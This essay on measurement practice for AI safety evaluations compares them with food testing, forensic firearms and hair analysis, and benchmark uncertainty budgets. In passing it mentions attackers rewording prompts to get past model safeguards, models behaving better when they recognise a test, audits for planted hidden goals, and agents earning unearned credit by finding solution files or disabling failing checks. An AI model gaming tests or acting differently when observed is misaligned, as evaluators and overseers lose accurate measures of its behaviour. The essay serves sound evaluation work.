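The upper bound is the value of p at which a run of n negatives has a 5% chance. With a perfect test, this means (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. With an imperfect test, it is about 3/(s·n).

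The formulas assume that each miss is independent of the others. ADRIA tried its new test on 100 strains of Salmonella, and three of them, including the typhoid type, initially gave negative results. If a batch contains only a strain that the method can't detect, s is zero, and every portion will test negative whether the laboratory tests five or 6,000.

### No failures in 1,000 attempts

AI evaluators can use the same bound. Suppose red-teamers make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model and none succeeds. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, ten million attempts of the same kind would produce about 30,000 successes. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but 1,000 attempts are too few to establish that. To lower the bound to one expected success in ten million attempts, the evaluator would need about 30 million attempts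 with no successes.

The 0.3% bound applies only to attempts to get dangerous instructions, and most chatbot conversations are not such attempts, so a reader can't multiply it by the model's ten million conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attempt, there are 10,000 attempts, and the bound allows up to 30 successes. Readers can make this calculation only if the evaluator describes what counted as an attempt.

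If the grader misses some harmful answers, the bound also rises, from 0.3% to 0.43% at a sensitivity of 70%. An evaluator can measure sensitivity much as ADRIA did, by mixing answers that experts have already judged harmful into the set being graded. These should include vague, partial and badly written answers, which are the equivalent of injured bacteria.

The bound also assumes that the n trials are independent. If the 1,000 attempts are 50 requests repeated 20 times each, and whether the model refuses depends mostly on the wording, the evaluator has closer to 50 independent trials. The bound would then be about 6%, 20 times as high. Repeating the requests helps show how random the model's answers are, but it adds little information about requests that nobody tried.

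Even with 1,000 different requests, the bound applies only to requests drawn in the same way. If testers wrote all of them in English, the result gives no bound for Swahili. The model may also behave better when it recognises a test, so test attempts could differ from real ones even if the wording were identical.

### An attacker doesn't choose at random

Salmonella does not move to avoid the inspector's scoop. If it did, random sampling would still work at the moment of the test, but the result would be little use afterwards. People who want dangerous instructions from a model can adapt in roughly this way, by reading a refusal, changing the wording and trying again.

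Suppose that one wording in a million gets past the model's safeguards every time. A tester who draws 1,000 wordings at random has a 0.1% chance of including one that works, and will almost certainly report no failures. The bound of 0.3% is correct, since the true rate for random wordings is 0.0001%. But an attacker who finds a working one can reuse it with a 100% success rate and post it online for others. The bound doesn't cover these attempts because it applies to the average over random wordings, and the attacker is no longer choosing at random.

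If random attempts succeeded at the bound of 0.3%, even an unskilled attacker who made 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of at least one success. One success may be enough if it reveals harmful instructions.

More random attempts would help against this patient but unskilled attacker. Against a skilled one, the evaluator needs people who search as an attacker would. If they find nothing, they can't turn that into a rate, but they can report the effort they made. Laboratories do something similar with burglary-resistant safes. A safe with the American TL-15 rating has withstood attack by expert testers with common tools for 15 minutes of working time. The rating doesn't include a probability that a burglar will get in, but a buyer can see that it doesn't cover a burglar who has an hour. An AI evaluator could report that five specialists worked for 400 hours, what access they had, and that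 they found no working attack.

The comparison is imperfect because tools for opening safes improve slowly, while a new way of getting past a model's safeguards can spread in a day. Attackers can also now use AI to search for one, so a result of 400 hours would need a date.

### Rewriting "we found no evidence"

The phrase in AI safety reports that most resembles the old "absence" is "we found no evidence of". Evaluators who find nothing can truthfully write it after 1,000 careful attempts or after an afternoon with a chatbot. Here are two invented examples, rewritten as a food laboratory might report them.

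The first is "We found no evidence that the model provides detailed help with biological weapons." With invented details, it could become:

> Detailed help with biological weapons: not detected in 1,000 attempts. We drew the attempts at random from a large set of single requests in English and tested the March 2 version with safeguards on. Our grader recognised 90 of 100 known harmful answers. For requests drawn from this set, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.33%. We did not test longer conversations or attacks that adapt to refusals.

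The last sentence goes further than a food report normally would, because the AI evaluator has no published method to refer readers to. The evaluator can't list everything it left out, so it will have to judge which omissions matter.

The second example is "Our audit found no signs of hidden goals." It could become:

> Four auditors did not detect any hidden goals in 300 hours. They could read the model's answers but not examine its internal activity. In earlier exercises with similar models, they found 14 of 20 goals that other researchers had planted. We cannot derive a failure rate from this result.

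The 3/n bound doesn't apply here because the auditors examined one model, which either has a hidden goal or doesn't. The sensitivity is still useful, because a reader who thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of a hidden goal should now put it at about 3%, if the auditors would have found a hidden goal in this model as often as they found the planted ones. That is a large assumption. The test was also small, and 14 out of 20 gives a 95% interval of 46% to 88% for the sensitivity. Food laboratories have the same worry about added bacteria, but they can at least compare them with some naturally contaminated food.

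Some negative statements don't fit the form. Anthropic's February judgement on Claude Opus 4.6 and automated AI research was based partly on expert opinion, so it has no single n and no false-negative rate. Anthropic could still list the tests the experts relied on.

### Would anyone read it?

A sceptic could object that readers will take "not detected in 1,000 attempts" to mean "safe", however the report is worded. European food law offers some support for this objection. Its table of limits now uses "not detected", but its instructions for interpreting Salmonella results still call a batch satisfactory if all the values "indicate the absence of the bacterium". If the European Commission left that wording in after changing the table, a busy hospital manager can hardly be expected to distinguish "not detected" from "absent".

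Research on other statements about uncertainty suggests that readers understand them better when the wording is accompanied by numbers. In an experiment published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues had people read sentences from the UN climate panel's reports. Readers consistently took phrases such as "very likely" to mean something less extreme than the panel's definition. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence also gave the numerical range. The experiment was about forecasts, not negative test results, so it is only indirect evidence for AI reports.

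It does suggest that the number of attempts and the upper bound should be in the same sentence as the finding, including in the summary, because many readers will never open the appendix. Some will still read that sentence as "safe", but a regulator or a company with a million users could put its own figures into the calculation, which "we found no evidence" doesn't allow. Replacing "no evidence of" with "not detected" would probably change little by itself.

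## Forensic comparison: accredited laboratories and unproven methods

A food laboratory can measure how often its test detects Salmonella by adding the bacteria to milk powder. Firearms examiners have testified in criminal trials for more than a century, but for most of that time there was little good evidence of how often they were right. Many of them now work in accredited laboratories, which keep records, investigate complaints and regularly test their staff's proficiency. Their history is a good test of whether accreditation makes laboratories honest in their claims.

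### The examiner as the instrument

Suppose police find a spent cartridge case at a shooting and later seize a pistol. An examiner fires the pistol in the laboratory and compares one of the new cartridge cases with the old one under a comparison microscope. The examiner first looks at class characteristics, which are features the gun's manufacturer chose, such as the shape of the firing pin. If these clearly differ, the cartridge cases came from different guns. If they agree, the examiner compares individual characteristics, the tiny marks that come from random imperfections, wear or damage. The examiner reports "identification" (the same gun), "elimination" (different guns) or "inconclusive". Examiners who compare hairs or fingerprints do much the same with other features.

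Firearms examiners rely on training and judgement because there is no agreed number of matching scratches that is enough for an identification. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) therefore describes the examiner as the instrument. A laboratory can maintain its microscopes perfectly and still not know how often its examiners are wrong.

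### The hair cases

The National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) called for mandatory accreditation of forensic laboratories and was also highly critical of their methods. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) quoted the 2009 report's finding that much forensic evidence reached trials "without any meaningful scientific validation". The National Research Council wanted both accreditation and research, and didn't offer either as a replacement for the other.

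Hair comparison was among the weakest methods. When the FBI used DNA in 2002 to check hairs that its examiners had matched under the microscope, 11% of the matches were between hairs from different people, according to PCAST. The FBI and the Justice Department later reviewed examiners' testimony. The Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony in at least 90% of Microscopic Hair* reports that, as of April 2015, the review had found erroneous statements in 257 of the 268 trials (96%) where the testimony helped the prosecution, and errors in 33 of 35 death-penalty cases. That doesn't mean the defendants were innocent, since other evidence may have been sound.

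Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) describes examiners who claimed that a hair came from one particular person, although hairs aren't distinctive enough to show that. Others attached a probability to the match without a database of hairs to calculate it from. According to the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), 26 of the 28 examiners made errors in their testimony or reports.

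The review covered cases from before 2000, and the FBI Laboratory first gained accreditation in 1998, so most of the bad testimony probably came before the laboratory was accredited. The cases are therefore weak evidence against accreditation, though critics sometimes cite them.

### Competence and validity

PCAST distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied, which courts had tended to conflate. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a measured error rate low enough for its intended use. Validity as applied means that a particular examiner used the method properly in a particular case. Proper use does not establish foundational validity, because two laboratories could follow the same hair-comparison procedure exactly, always agree, and both be wrong.

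When a method depends on judgement, PCAST wants researchers to test it as a black box by giving many examiners many samples of known origin and counting the wrong answers. PCAST considers an examiner's statement that two samples look alike scientifically meaningless without such a count, and it doesn't accept experience or professional practices as substitutes.

Accreditation mostly concerns a laboratory's competence. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to validate methods it develops itself, but for an established standard method, the laboratory only has to verify that it can perform the method properly. If a whole profession accepts a method, each laboratory can assume that someone else has shown that it works. The scope that ANAB (2020), an American accreditation body, issued to the District of Columbia's forensic laboratory has columns for the type of examination, the item and the equipment,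 but not for the error rate.

### The District of Columbia laboratory

The District of Columbia's forensic laboratory opened in 2012, partly in response to the National Research Council's advice to separate forensic work from the police, and gained accreditation in October 2013. *DC Department of Forensic Sciences Laboratory Assessment Report* (2021), by SNA International, a consultancy the city hired, describes how the laboratory lost its accreditation.

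The trouble began with two cartridge cases from two 2015 killings. Five of the laboratory's examiners concluded that the same gun had fired both, and two concluded that different guns had. Managers settled on "inconclusive" as a compromise, but an examiner should give that answer when the marks are too poor to support a conclusion, not when colleagues disagree. SNA International agreed with experts hired by the prosecutors that the class characteristics clearly differed, which made elimination (a finding of different guns) the right answer.

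ANAB suspended the laboratory on April 2, 2021, and withdrew its accreditation in all five forensic disciplines a month later. Sale (2021), in *Immediate Suspension of the Department of Forensic Sciences’ ANAB Accreditation*, cited credible evidence that the laboratory had deliberately concealed information from assessors. International rules require an accreditation body to start withdrawing accreditation in such a case. The laboratory appealed. According to WTOP's *Documents* (2021), it acknowledged that it hadn't handed over a presentation about the disputed evidence but denied deliberately concealing anything.

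All the fingerprint unit's examiners passed their proficiency tests between March 2019 and October 2021. Yet an outside firm re-examined 45 of the unit's cases and found that examiners had misjudged which prints were good enough to compare in 42 of them. In one case they had rejected seven of nine prints and identified nobody. The outside firm considered eight of the nine usable and matched seven to one person. The laboratory had sent out these cases after discovering that staff were misusing a piece of software, so they weren't a random sample. Still, the proficiency tests evidently missed a serious weakness. In 2012, before the unit was part of the new laboratory, the same firm had tested 11 of the unit's examiners, and only two had passed. The unit gained accreditation the following year, and SNA International found no sign that the laboratory had acted on the 2012 results.

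These were failures of competence and, if ANAB was right, of honesty, and accreditation is supposed to catch both. But even a competent and honest firearms unit would have needed evidence that firearms comparison works.

### How the error rate moves

Monson and colleagues, who work for the FBI, published the largest study of this kind. They gave 173 volunteer examiners sets of bullets and cartridge cases from known guns, and the examiners made 8,640 comparisons. These are the answers for bullets, without the few that the researchers excluded:

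| True origin | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| Different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |

The most serious error is a false identification, because it can link an innocent person's gun to a crime. Examiners made 20 of these in 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns, or 0.7%. Excluding inconclusive answers raises the rate to 20 in 981, or 2.0%. Counting them as errors gives an error rate of 1,881 in 2,842, or 66%.

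Monson and colleagues defend the first figure, arguing that an "inconclusive" answer can't be false because the examiner has made no claim about where the bullet came from. Damaged bullets often don't carry enough detail for a definite answer, and penalising caution could push examiners to guess. Albright and Scurich (2024) reply in *A call for open science in forensics* that the examiners in effect chose which comparisons would count, and naturally did well on those they found easier.

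Both arguments have some force, but neither settles which single number a court should hear. An examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would have an error rate of 0% and be useless. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) recommends publishing the whole table, which makes the dispute look rather unnecessary because readers can work out whichever rate they need. The table also shows that examiners in this study answered "inconclusive" for 65% of the bullets from different guns but only 20% of those from the same gun, so a juror could reasonably treat that answer as mild evidence against a match.

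AI evaluators face a similar problem with refusals. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 40 and refuses 40. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluator counts the refusals and 33% if it leaves them out. An evaluator that publishes all three counts doesn't have to settle which percentage is right.

The FBI study has other weaknesses. Albright and Scurich point out that the examiners were volunteers, that many dropped out, and that some of the supposedly difficult comparisons were easy because the class characteristics differed. Monson and colleagues argue that their samples were generally harder than real casework. Examiners also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. With bullets, 139 of the 173 made no false identifications or eliminations, while one wrongly identified four of 18 sets from different guns. Most examiners worked in accredited laboratories (139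 of the 157 who answered a question about accreditation), so a juror can't infer an examiner's error rate from the accreditation mark.

### A proficiency test that went badly

Commercial proficiency tests for firearms examiners usually produce error rates of 1% or less. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines an exception from 2023. About 280 examiners compared four bullets with a reference gun that had fired none of them. One bullet came from an obviously different type of gun. For the other three, about 19% of the answers were false identifications and 48% were inconclusive. When the inconclusive answers are excluded, 37% of the remaining answers were false identifications.

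Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match. One examiner, from an accredited laboratory, had misunderstood a policy change and thought inconclusive answers were no longer allowed. The bullets also varied between test kits, so some examiners had a harder test than others. The 19% is therefore no better an estimate of errors in real cases than the usual 1%. The company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier, which is relevant to anyone planning proficiency tests for AI evaluators.

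### Blind tests at Houston

Examiners who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual or look for the answer they think the tester wants. The Houston Forensic Science Center, an accredited laboratory, avoids this by slipping mock cases into its ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the programme, which supplements the proficiency tests that accreditation requires.

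Quality staff, who work separately from the examiners, create the mock firearms evidence using guns such as those police are about to destroy. They package it like a normal police submission and may mark bullets with ink visible only under ultraviolet light, so they can later tell which gun fired each one. In one count across the laboratory's departments, analysts recognised only 51 of 901 completed mock cases as tests.

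*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 cases completed by June 2021. Examiners made no false identifications in 143 comparisons of items from different guns, and no false eliminations in 386 comparisons of items from the same gun. They answered "inconclusive" in 74% of the different-gun comparisons and 31% of the same-gun comparisons. The laboratory accepted all the inconclusive answers as satisfactory, partly because staff had deliberately made some of the evidence difficult.

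The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 2% on the rate of false identifications. The true bound is higher because many of the 143 comparisons came from the same cases and weren't independent. Two examiners had to agree on each result, so the figures describe the laboratory's whole procedure rather than an individual examiner's accuracy. Even so, they are better evidence about Houston's everyday work than a perfect score on an announced test.

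An AI evaluator could copy the method by building test tasks from real users' requests and mixing them into ordinary traffic. Counting how often the model detected a test would be harder than in Houston, because the model's output may not show it.

### What experts may not say

The hair examiners' worst mistakes were in what they told juries, and the Justice Department has since restricted its experts' wording. In the Department of Justice's *Recommendations of the National Commission on Forensic Science* (2016), the Attorney General told the department's laboratories to make sure that examiners weren't using the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty". An advisory commission had concluded that it has no scientific meaning. Under rules in force since August 2023, the department's firearms examiners may not:

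- claim that two marks came from the same source "to the exclusion of all other sources";
- describe their methods as infallible or as having a zero error rate;
- claim 100% certainty, or use "reasonable scientific certainty" unless a judge or the law requires it;
- cite the number of examinations in their careers as a measure of how accurate a conclusion is;
- give a numerical probability without relevant data to support it.

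The Department of Justice has similar rules for fingerprint examiners. They don't bind state or local laboratories.

The firearms rules still permit "identification", which they define as the examiner's opinion that the chance of two different sources is so small that it is "negligible". A juror could easily take that chance to be zero, and the rules don't require the examiner to mention a measured error rate. AI evaluators could adopt a similar list of prohibited terms, starting with "safe" when it has no stated conditions. But as with "not detected", changing the wording would tell readers little unless the report also gave the relevant numbers.

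### In defence of accreditation

The District of Columbia case is also the best argument for accreditation. In 2014 an outside expert working for the prosecutors questioned how the laboratory interpreted mixtures of several people's DNA. ANAB audited the DNA unit, found eight major failures to meet the requirements and one minor one, and suspended the unit's accreditation in April 2015. It lifted the suspension in February 2016, after the laboratory made corrections. In the larger scandal of 2021, the laboratory lost its accreditation. District law requires it to be accredited, so the withdrawal halted all its internal forensic work, as the DC Department of Forensic Sciences has acknowledged. SNA International could then review about 20,000 documents to find out what had gone wrong. By January 2025 the laboratory had regained accreditation for fingerprints, biology and chemistry, according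 to the DC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Bowser Announces Reaccreditation of DC Department of Forensic Sciences Latent Fingerprint* (2025).

An AI evaluator that concealed a disputed result might lose its reputation, but currently no outside body could take away its accreditation.

The weakness is that the prosecutors' experts found the problem both times. ANAB had assessed the laboratory in 2020 and, according to the DC Department of Forensic Sciences' *SAB WebEx Board Meeting Minutes* (2021), had also reviewed the firearms unit by January 2021. It suspended the laboratory only after the prosecutors' experts reported in March. In fairness to ANAB, assessors can't examine what a laboratory hides from them. But the 2015 corrections were limited to the DNA unit, which SNA International considers a missed opportunity to find the problems elsewhere. Accreditation worked well once a customer with money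 and expertise had complained, but members of the public who read an AI safety report rarely have either.

### A precise result from the wrong test

A well-run laboratory can report a precise result from a test that doesn't measure what the laboratory says it measures. An accredited AI evaluator might give a model 500 multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology, record the version and settings, have a second person check the scoring, and report 84% ± 3 points. Its assessors might find nothing wrong. But suppose the summary describes the score as the model's ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon. If nobody has shown that beginners achieve more with higher-scoring models, the evaluator has the same problem as the hair examiners, even though its work is better documented. The ±3 covers chance variation in the answers, not whether the questions measure that ability, which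 is the problem of construct validity.

The equivalent of PCAST's black-box study would have beginners attempt harmless but comparable laboratory work with each of several models that have different scores, and test whether the scores predict how well the beginners do. This would be expensive, but not every evaluator would have to repeat it, just as many forensic laboratories can rely on one large study of examiners. It would also need updating as models changed. A comparable study of tests for hidden goals would have to rely mostly on models in which researchers had deliberately planted such goals.

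Courts relied on forensic comparisons for decades before researchers measured the error rates, and accrediting the laboratories did little to speed up that research. An accreditation body for AI evaluators could instead refuse to include a test in any evaluator's scope until someone had published evidence that the test measures the property named in the scope. Very few tests would probably meet this requirement at first.

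## A language-model benchmark score: building its uncertainty

The invented biology evaluator reported 84% ± 3 points, and it could calculate the ±3 from just the score and the number of questions. Many evaluators stop there, and some report no interval. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) notes that SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and Tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents, give scores without intervals. A water laboratory would also consider other factors that could have changed the result.

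### From 83 correct answers to an interval

The calculation behind ISED's interval of 74% to 89%, for 83 correct answers out of 100, begins with the standard uncertainty of a proportion:

u = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.83 × 0.17/100) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

Doubling u gives 83 ± 7.5, or about 75.5% to 90.5%. ISED's interval sits slightly lower because u depends on the true rate. u would be 4.3 points if the true rate were 75% but 3.0 if it were 90%, so a true rate below 83% can more easily produce an 83 by luck than one equally far above it. Edwin Wilson's 1927 formula allows for this and reproduces ISED's figures.

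The interval is for the model's average score over all similar questions. ISED describes it as the range of scores to expect from a different set of such questions, which slightly overstates its coverage. The second set's score would also vary by chance, so it would fall outside the interval roughly one time in six, not one in 20.

It also depends on four assumptions, and few benchmarks meet all of them: the evaluator picked the questions at random from a large stock of similar ones, the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another, the grader made no mistakes, and a different prompt would have given the same score.

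### These questions, or questions like them?

Some readers want to know how well the model does on these 100 questions, and others want to know how well it would do on similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The distinction is much like the one between the amount of lead in a bottle of sampled water and the amount in the water at the tap.

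Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different intervals because they have different sources of variation. Suppose that, over many runs, the model always gets 76 of the 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 14. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 83%. A single run's score can differ from 83% only by chance on those 14 questions, and averaging over more runs reduces that variation. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because of the evaluator's choice of questions, and repeating the same questions can't reduce that uncertainty.

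| Runs of each question | U for these 100 questions | U for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 points | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.5 points |

An evaluator who wants a better estimate of generalized accuracy should therefore spend the money on new questions. But repeated runs have another use. Researchers at Princeton University point out that an agent that always fails the same tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails different tasks each time. Only the first agent's developer knows which tasks it will fail, and can fix those weaknesses or keep the agent away from those tasks.

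The NIST report also tries out a technique that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation, the generalized linear mixed model. The evaluator estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, and assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. In its simplest form:

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A language model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance for a question of difficulty 2. The technique treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions, often with a bell-curve distribution. The generalized accuracy is the average chance of success over that whole population, not just the questions in the benchmark.

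Keller and colleagues applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The methods gave similar scores but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula with the square root made the intervals much too wide. For generalized accuracy, the formula was valid but gave the widest intervals. Using several runs per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The mixed model does this by assuming more about the data, so its interval could be wrong if the assumptions are poor. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions.

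Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully announce that its model beat a rival on GPQA-Diamond without good evidence that the model is better at graduate-level science questions in general.

The mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. They answered each question more consistently on "Penguins in a Table", but their performance varied more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore reduce the score's uncertainty more on "Formal Fallacies", while extra questions would reduce it more on "Penguins in a Table".

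### Related questions and paired comparisons

Questions often come in groups. Suppose the 100 questions are about 20 passages of text, with five questions on each. A model that misreads a passage will tend to get several of its questions wrong. If the correlation between results on the same passage is 0.3, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large as the simple formula gives. The standard uncertainty rises from 3.8 to 5.6 points, and the 100 questions give about as much precision as 45 independent ones.

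METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, has this problem with its roughly 230 tasks, which belong to about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. It uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which it describes in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A computer draws families at random, with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the result. The spread of results over many repetitions gives the interval. Because an unusual family can appear twice or not at all, the interval is wider than if every task were treated as independent.

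Testing two models on the same questions, by contrast, makes the comparison between them more precise. ISED's doubt about the rival with 87 correct answers is justified for 100 questions, but it rests on overlapping intervals. These are a poor test because much of the luck in choosing questions affects both models equally. Suppose the percentages were the same on 400 questions. Both models answer 320 correctly, the rival alone answers another 28, and the first model alone answers another 12. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a difference of 4 ± 5.0 points. Comparing them question by question gives 4 ± 3.1, so the rival is probably better, even though the separate intervals still overlap.

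When many models are compared, some pairs will seem to differ by luck alone. Among 22 equally good models there are 231 pairs, and a test with a 5% error rate would wrongly flag about 12 of them as different. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents free software that widens the intervals to allow for this and marks statistical ties in the ranking. Few leaderboards do the same, perhaps because they would then have far more shared places.

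### An uncertainty budget for the score

A laboratory would now list the other sources and combine them, following the GUM method. The figures below are illustrative.

| Source | How the evaluator could estimate it | Standard uncertainty (points) | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sampling | Formula for a proportion | 3.8 | 14.4 |
| Prompt format | Rerun the test with several formats | 2.0 | 4.0 |
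| Grader error | Have experts regrade some answers | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Combined | | 4.5 | 20.7 |

U is therefore about 9 points, and the score becomes 83% ± 9. With 1,000 questions, the first row would shrink to 1.2 points but the other two would stay the same, so U would be about 5.5. An evaluator who counted only question sampling would report ±2.4 with the same 1,000 questions.

The grader's 1.5 points could come from experts checking 200 graded answers. Suppose they find that the grader, often another language model, wrongly passed five and wrongly failed four. These mistakes nearly cancel, but the estimate of the grader's average error still has a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points. If the grader had instead wrongly passed all nine, it would be inflating scores by about 4.5 points. The evaluator should then correct the score to 78.5%, as a chemist corrects for poor recovery, and still include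 about 1.5 points for the uncertainty of the correction.

The answer key can also be wrong. When Princeton's researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from Tau-bench, agents' predictions of their own success became more accurate in almost every case. With those tasks included, an agent that was rightly confident in its answer could be marked wrong and so look overconfident.

The budget has no row for run-to-run variation, the source of uncertainty that evaluators most often measure, because the 3.8 already includes it. In the earlier example, a single run recorded each of the 14 uncertain questions as right or wrong, and the spread used in the formula includes that luck. An evaluator who ran the test five times, found that scores varied by 1.9 points and added a row for it would count the same luck twice and get 4.2 instead of 3.8.

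The prompt row can contain the same mistake. If scores from several prompt formats have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, some of that spread is also run-to-run variation. Subtracting the run-to-run variance and taking the square root, √(2.7² − 1.9²), gives a prompt effect of about 2 points.

### What the measurements show

Messing took three benchmarks apart in this way and got quite different budgets for them.

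| Source | Illustrative figure | What Messing found | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | 2.0 points | Accuracy of 83.9% to 85.3% across four formats | MMLU (multiple choice) |
| Scaffold | None | 3.5 points | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (agent tasks) |
| Grader | 1.5 points | 73% of the variance | AILuminate (safety) |
| Repeat runs | Within the 3.8 | Under 0.5% of the variance | AILuminate (safety) |

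On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with an answer key and no AI grader, differences among the four prompt formats suggest a standard uncertainty of perhaps 0.7 points. Adding it to the 3.8 hardly changes the total. But Messing had excluded a fifth format, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so many of the model's answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. A poorly chosen prompt can account for most of the uncertainty, so the evaluator has to decide which prompts are fair versions of the test before measuring how much they matter. Formatting can matter far more in other settings. Messing cites Sclar and colleagues, who found in 2024 that it could change a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points.

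Agents also need a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs it step by step. Messing estimated from 22,198 attempts by 17 models with six scaffolds that the choice of scaffold raises or lowers a particular model's score by about 3.5 points, beyond any effect it has on all models. If the score of 83 came from 100 agent tasks, then 3.8 and 3.5 would combine to 5.2, and U would be about 10 points before allowing for the grader.

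For the safety benchmark, three AI judges decided whether 141 answers from four models were safe. Most were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed over a small number of borderline refusals. The choice of judges, and how they reacted to particular answers and prompts, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the uncertainty. In this test and one on political text, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the true ones were two to three times as large. With only three judges and so few difficult cases, the exact shares could easily differ in other tests. Still, an evaluator who relies on one AI judge to decide what is safe should probably put far more than 1.5 points in the grader row.

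Collecting more data doesn't make up for a source of uncertainty that the evaluator left out. In a simulation of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, Messing replaced the voters with one AI judge and one prompt. With 2,000 matches, the nominal 95% interval contained the right value only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around that judge's results.

Variation between repeat runs added little to the uncertainty here, but it can add more in other evaluations. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues, also cited by Messing, reported standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine points between runs, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.

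Several well-known benchmarks nevertheless base their intervals only on repeat runs. Terminal-Bench's published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of adjacent entries on its leaderboard, while Messing's wider ones separate none. OpenAI has acknowledged in a system card that its method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". In NIST's terms, such an interval suits benchmark accuracy but misleads readers who take it for generalized accuracy. One added sentence would prevent that: "The interval covers repeated runs of these 89 tasks but not the choice of tasks or scaffold."

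### Elicitation: a score as a lower bound

Each source of uncertainty in the budget so far could raise or lower the score, so a ± is appropriate. Weak elicitation only lowers it, and widening the interval to cover the shortfall would have the same drawback as widening it for a known bias in a measurement of lead. The evaluator should keep the ± unchanged and describe the score as a lower bound on what the model can do, within the stated uncertainty.

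That works only if the evaluator improved the prompts on questions other than the scored ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failing to keep the two sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. If a 100-question test has 25 left for the final score, u from question sampling doubles to 7.5 points and U is 15. An evaluator with thousands of questions could tune on a much smaller share.

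Weak elicitation lowers a score, while trying many set-ups and publishing only the best result inflates it. Singh and colleagues, cited by Messing, report that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4, and that only the top variant's score became public. The best score from 27 equally good variants will, on average, be about two standard deviations too high. If the standard deviation is 2.0 points, as the illustrative budget assumes for prompt format, luck adds about 4 points. An evaluator can avoid this inflation by choosing the best set-up on the tuning questions and then scoring it on fresh ones.

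A declaration should give the effort and, ideally, whether it was still paying off:

Two engineers spent 40 hours improving the prompts and tools, using separate questions. The last ten hours raised the score on those questions by 3 points, so more work would probably raise it further. The ±9 does not account for this possible increase.

### Contamination: a score that may be too high

If a model's training data included the test questions, it may reproduce answers that it couldn't have worked out. This usually inflates the score, and the evaluator rarely has access to the training data to check. The International Network warns that agents may also get credit they haven't earned by searching for the answers online, finding solution files left in the test environment, or disabling checks they are failing.

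ISED recommends keeping part of the test secret and comparing scores on the secret and published parts. Suppose a model gets 90% of 400 published questions right but only 80% of 100 secret ones. The difference is 10 ± 8.5 points, so it probably isn't luck, but the secret questions may be harder. Testing an older model, trained before anyone published the questions, would help show whether they are. ISED adds that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators may have to keep a large proportion secret.

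METR made this comparison for its own tasks, about 15% of which are public. Most models did about equally well without the public ones. But for Claude Opus 4.6, METR's main measure of ability fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. The drop came almost entirely from a few tasks about optimising software, which this model is generally good at, and METR suspects it mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. A gap between public and secret questions is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove contamination.

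Subtracting a guessed amount for contamination would be hard to defend. It is better to put the secret questions first:

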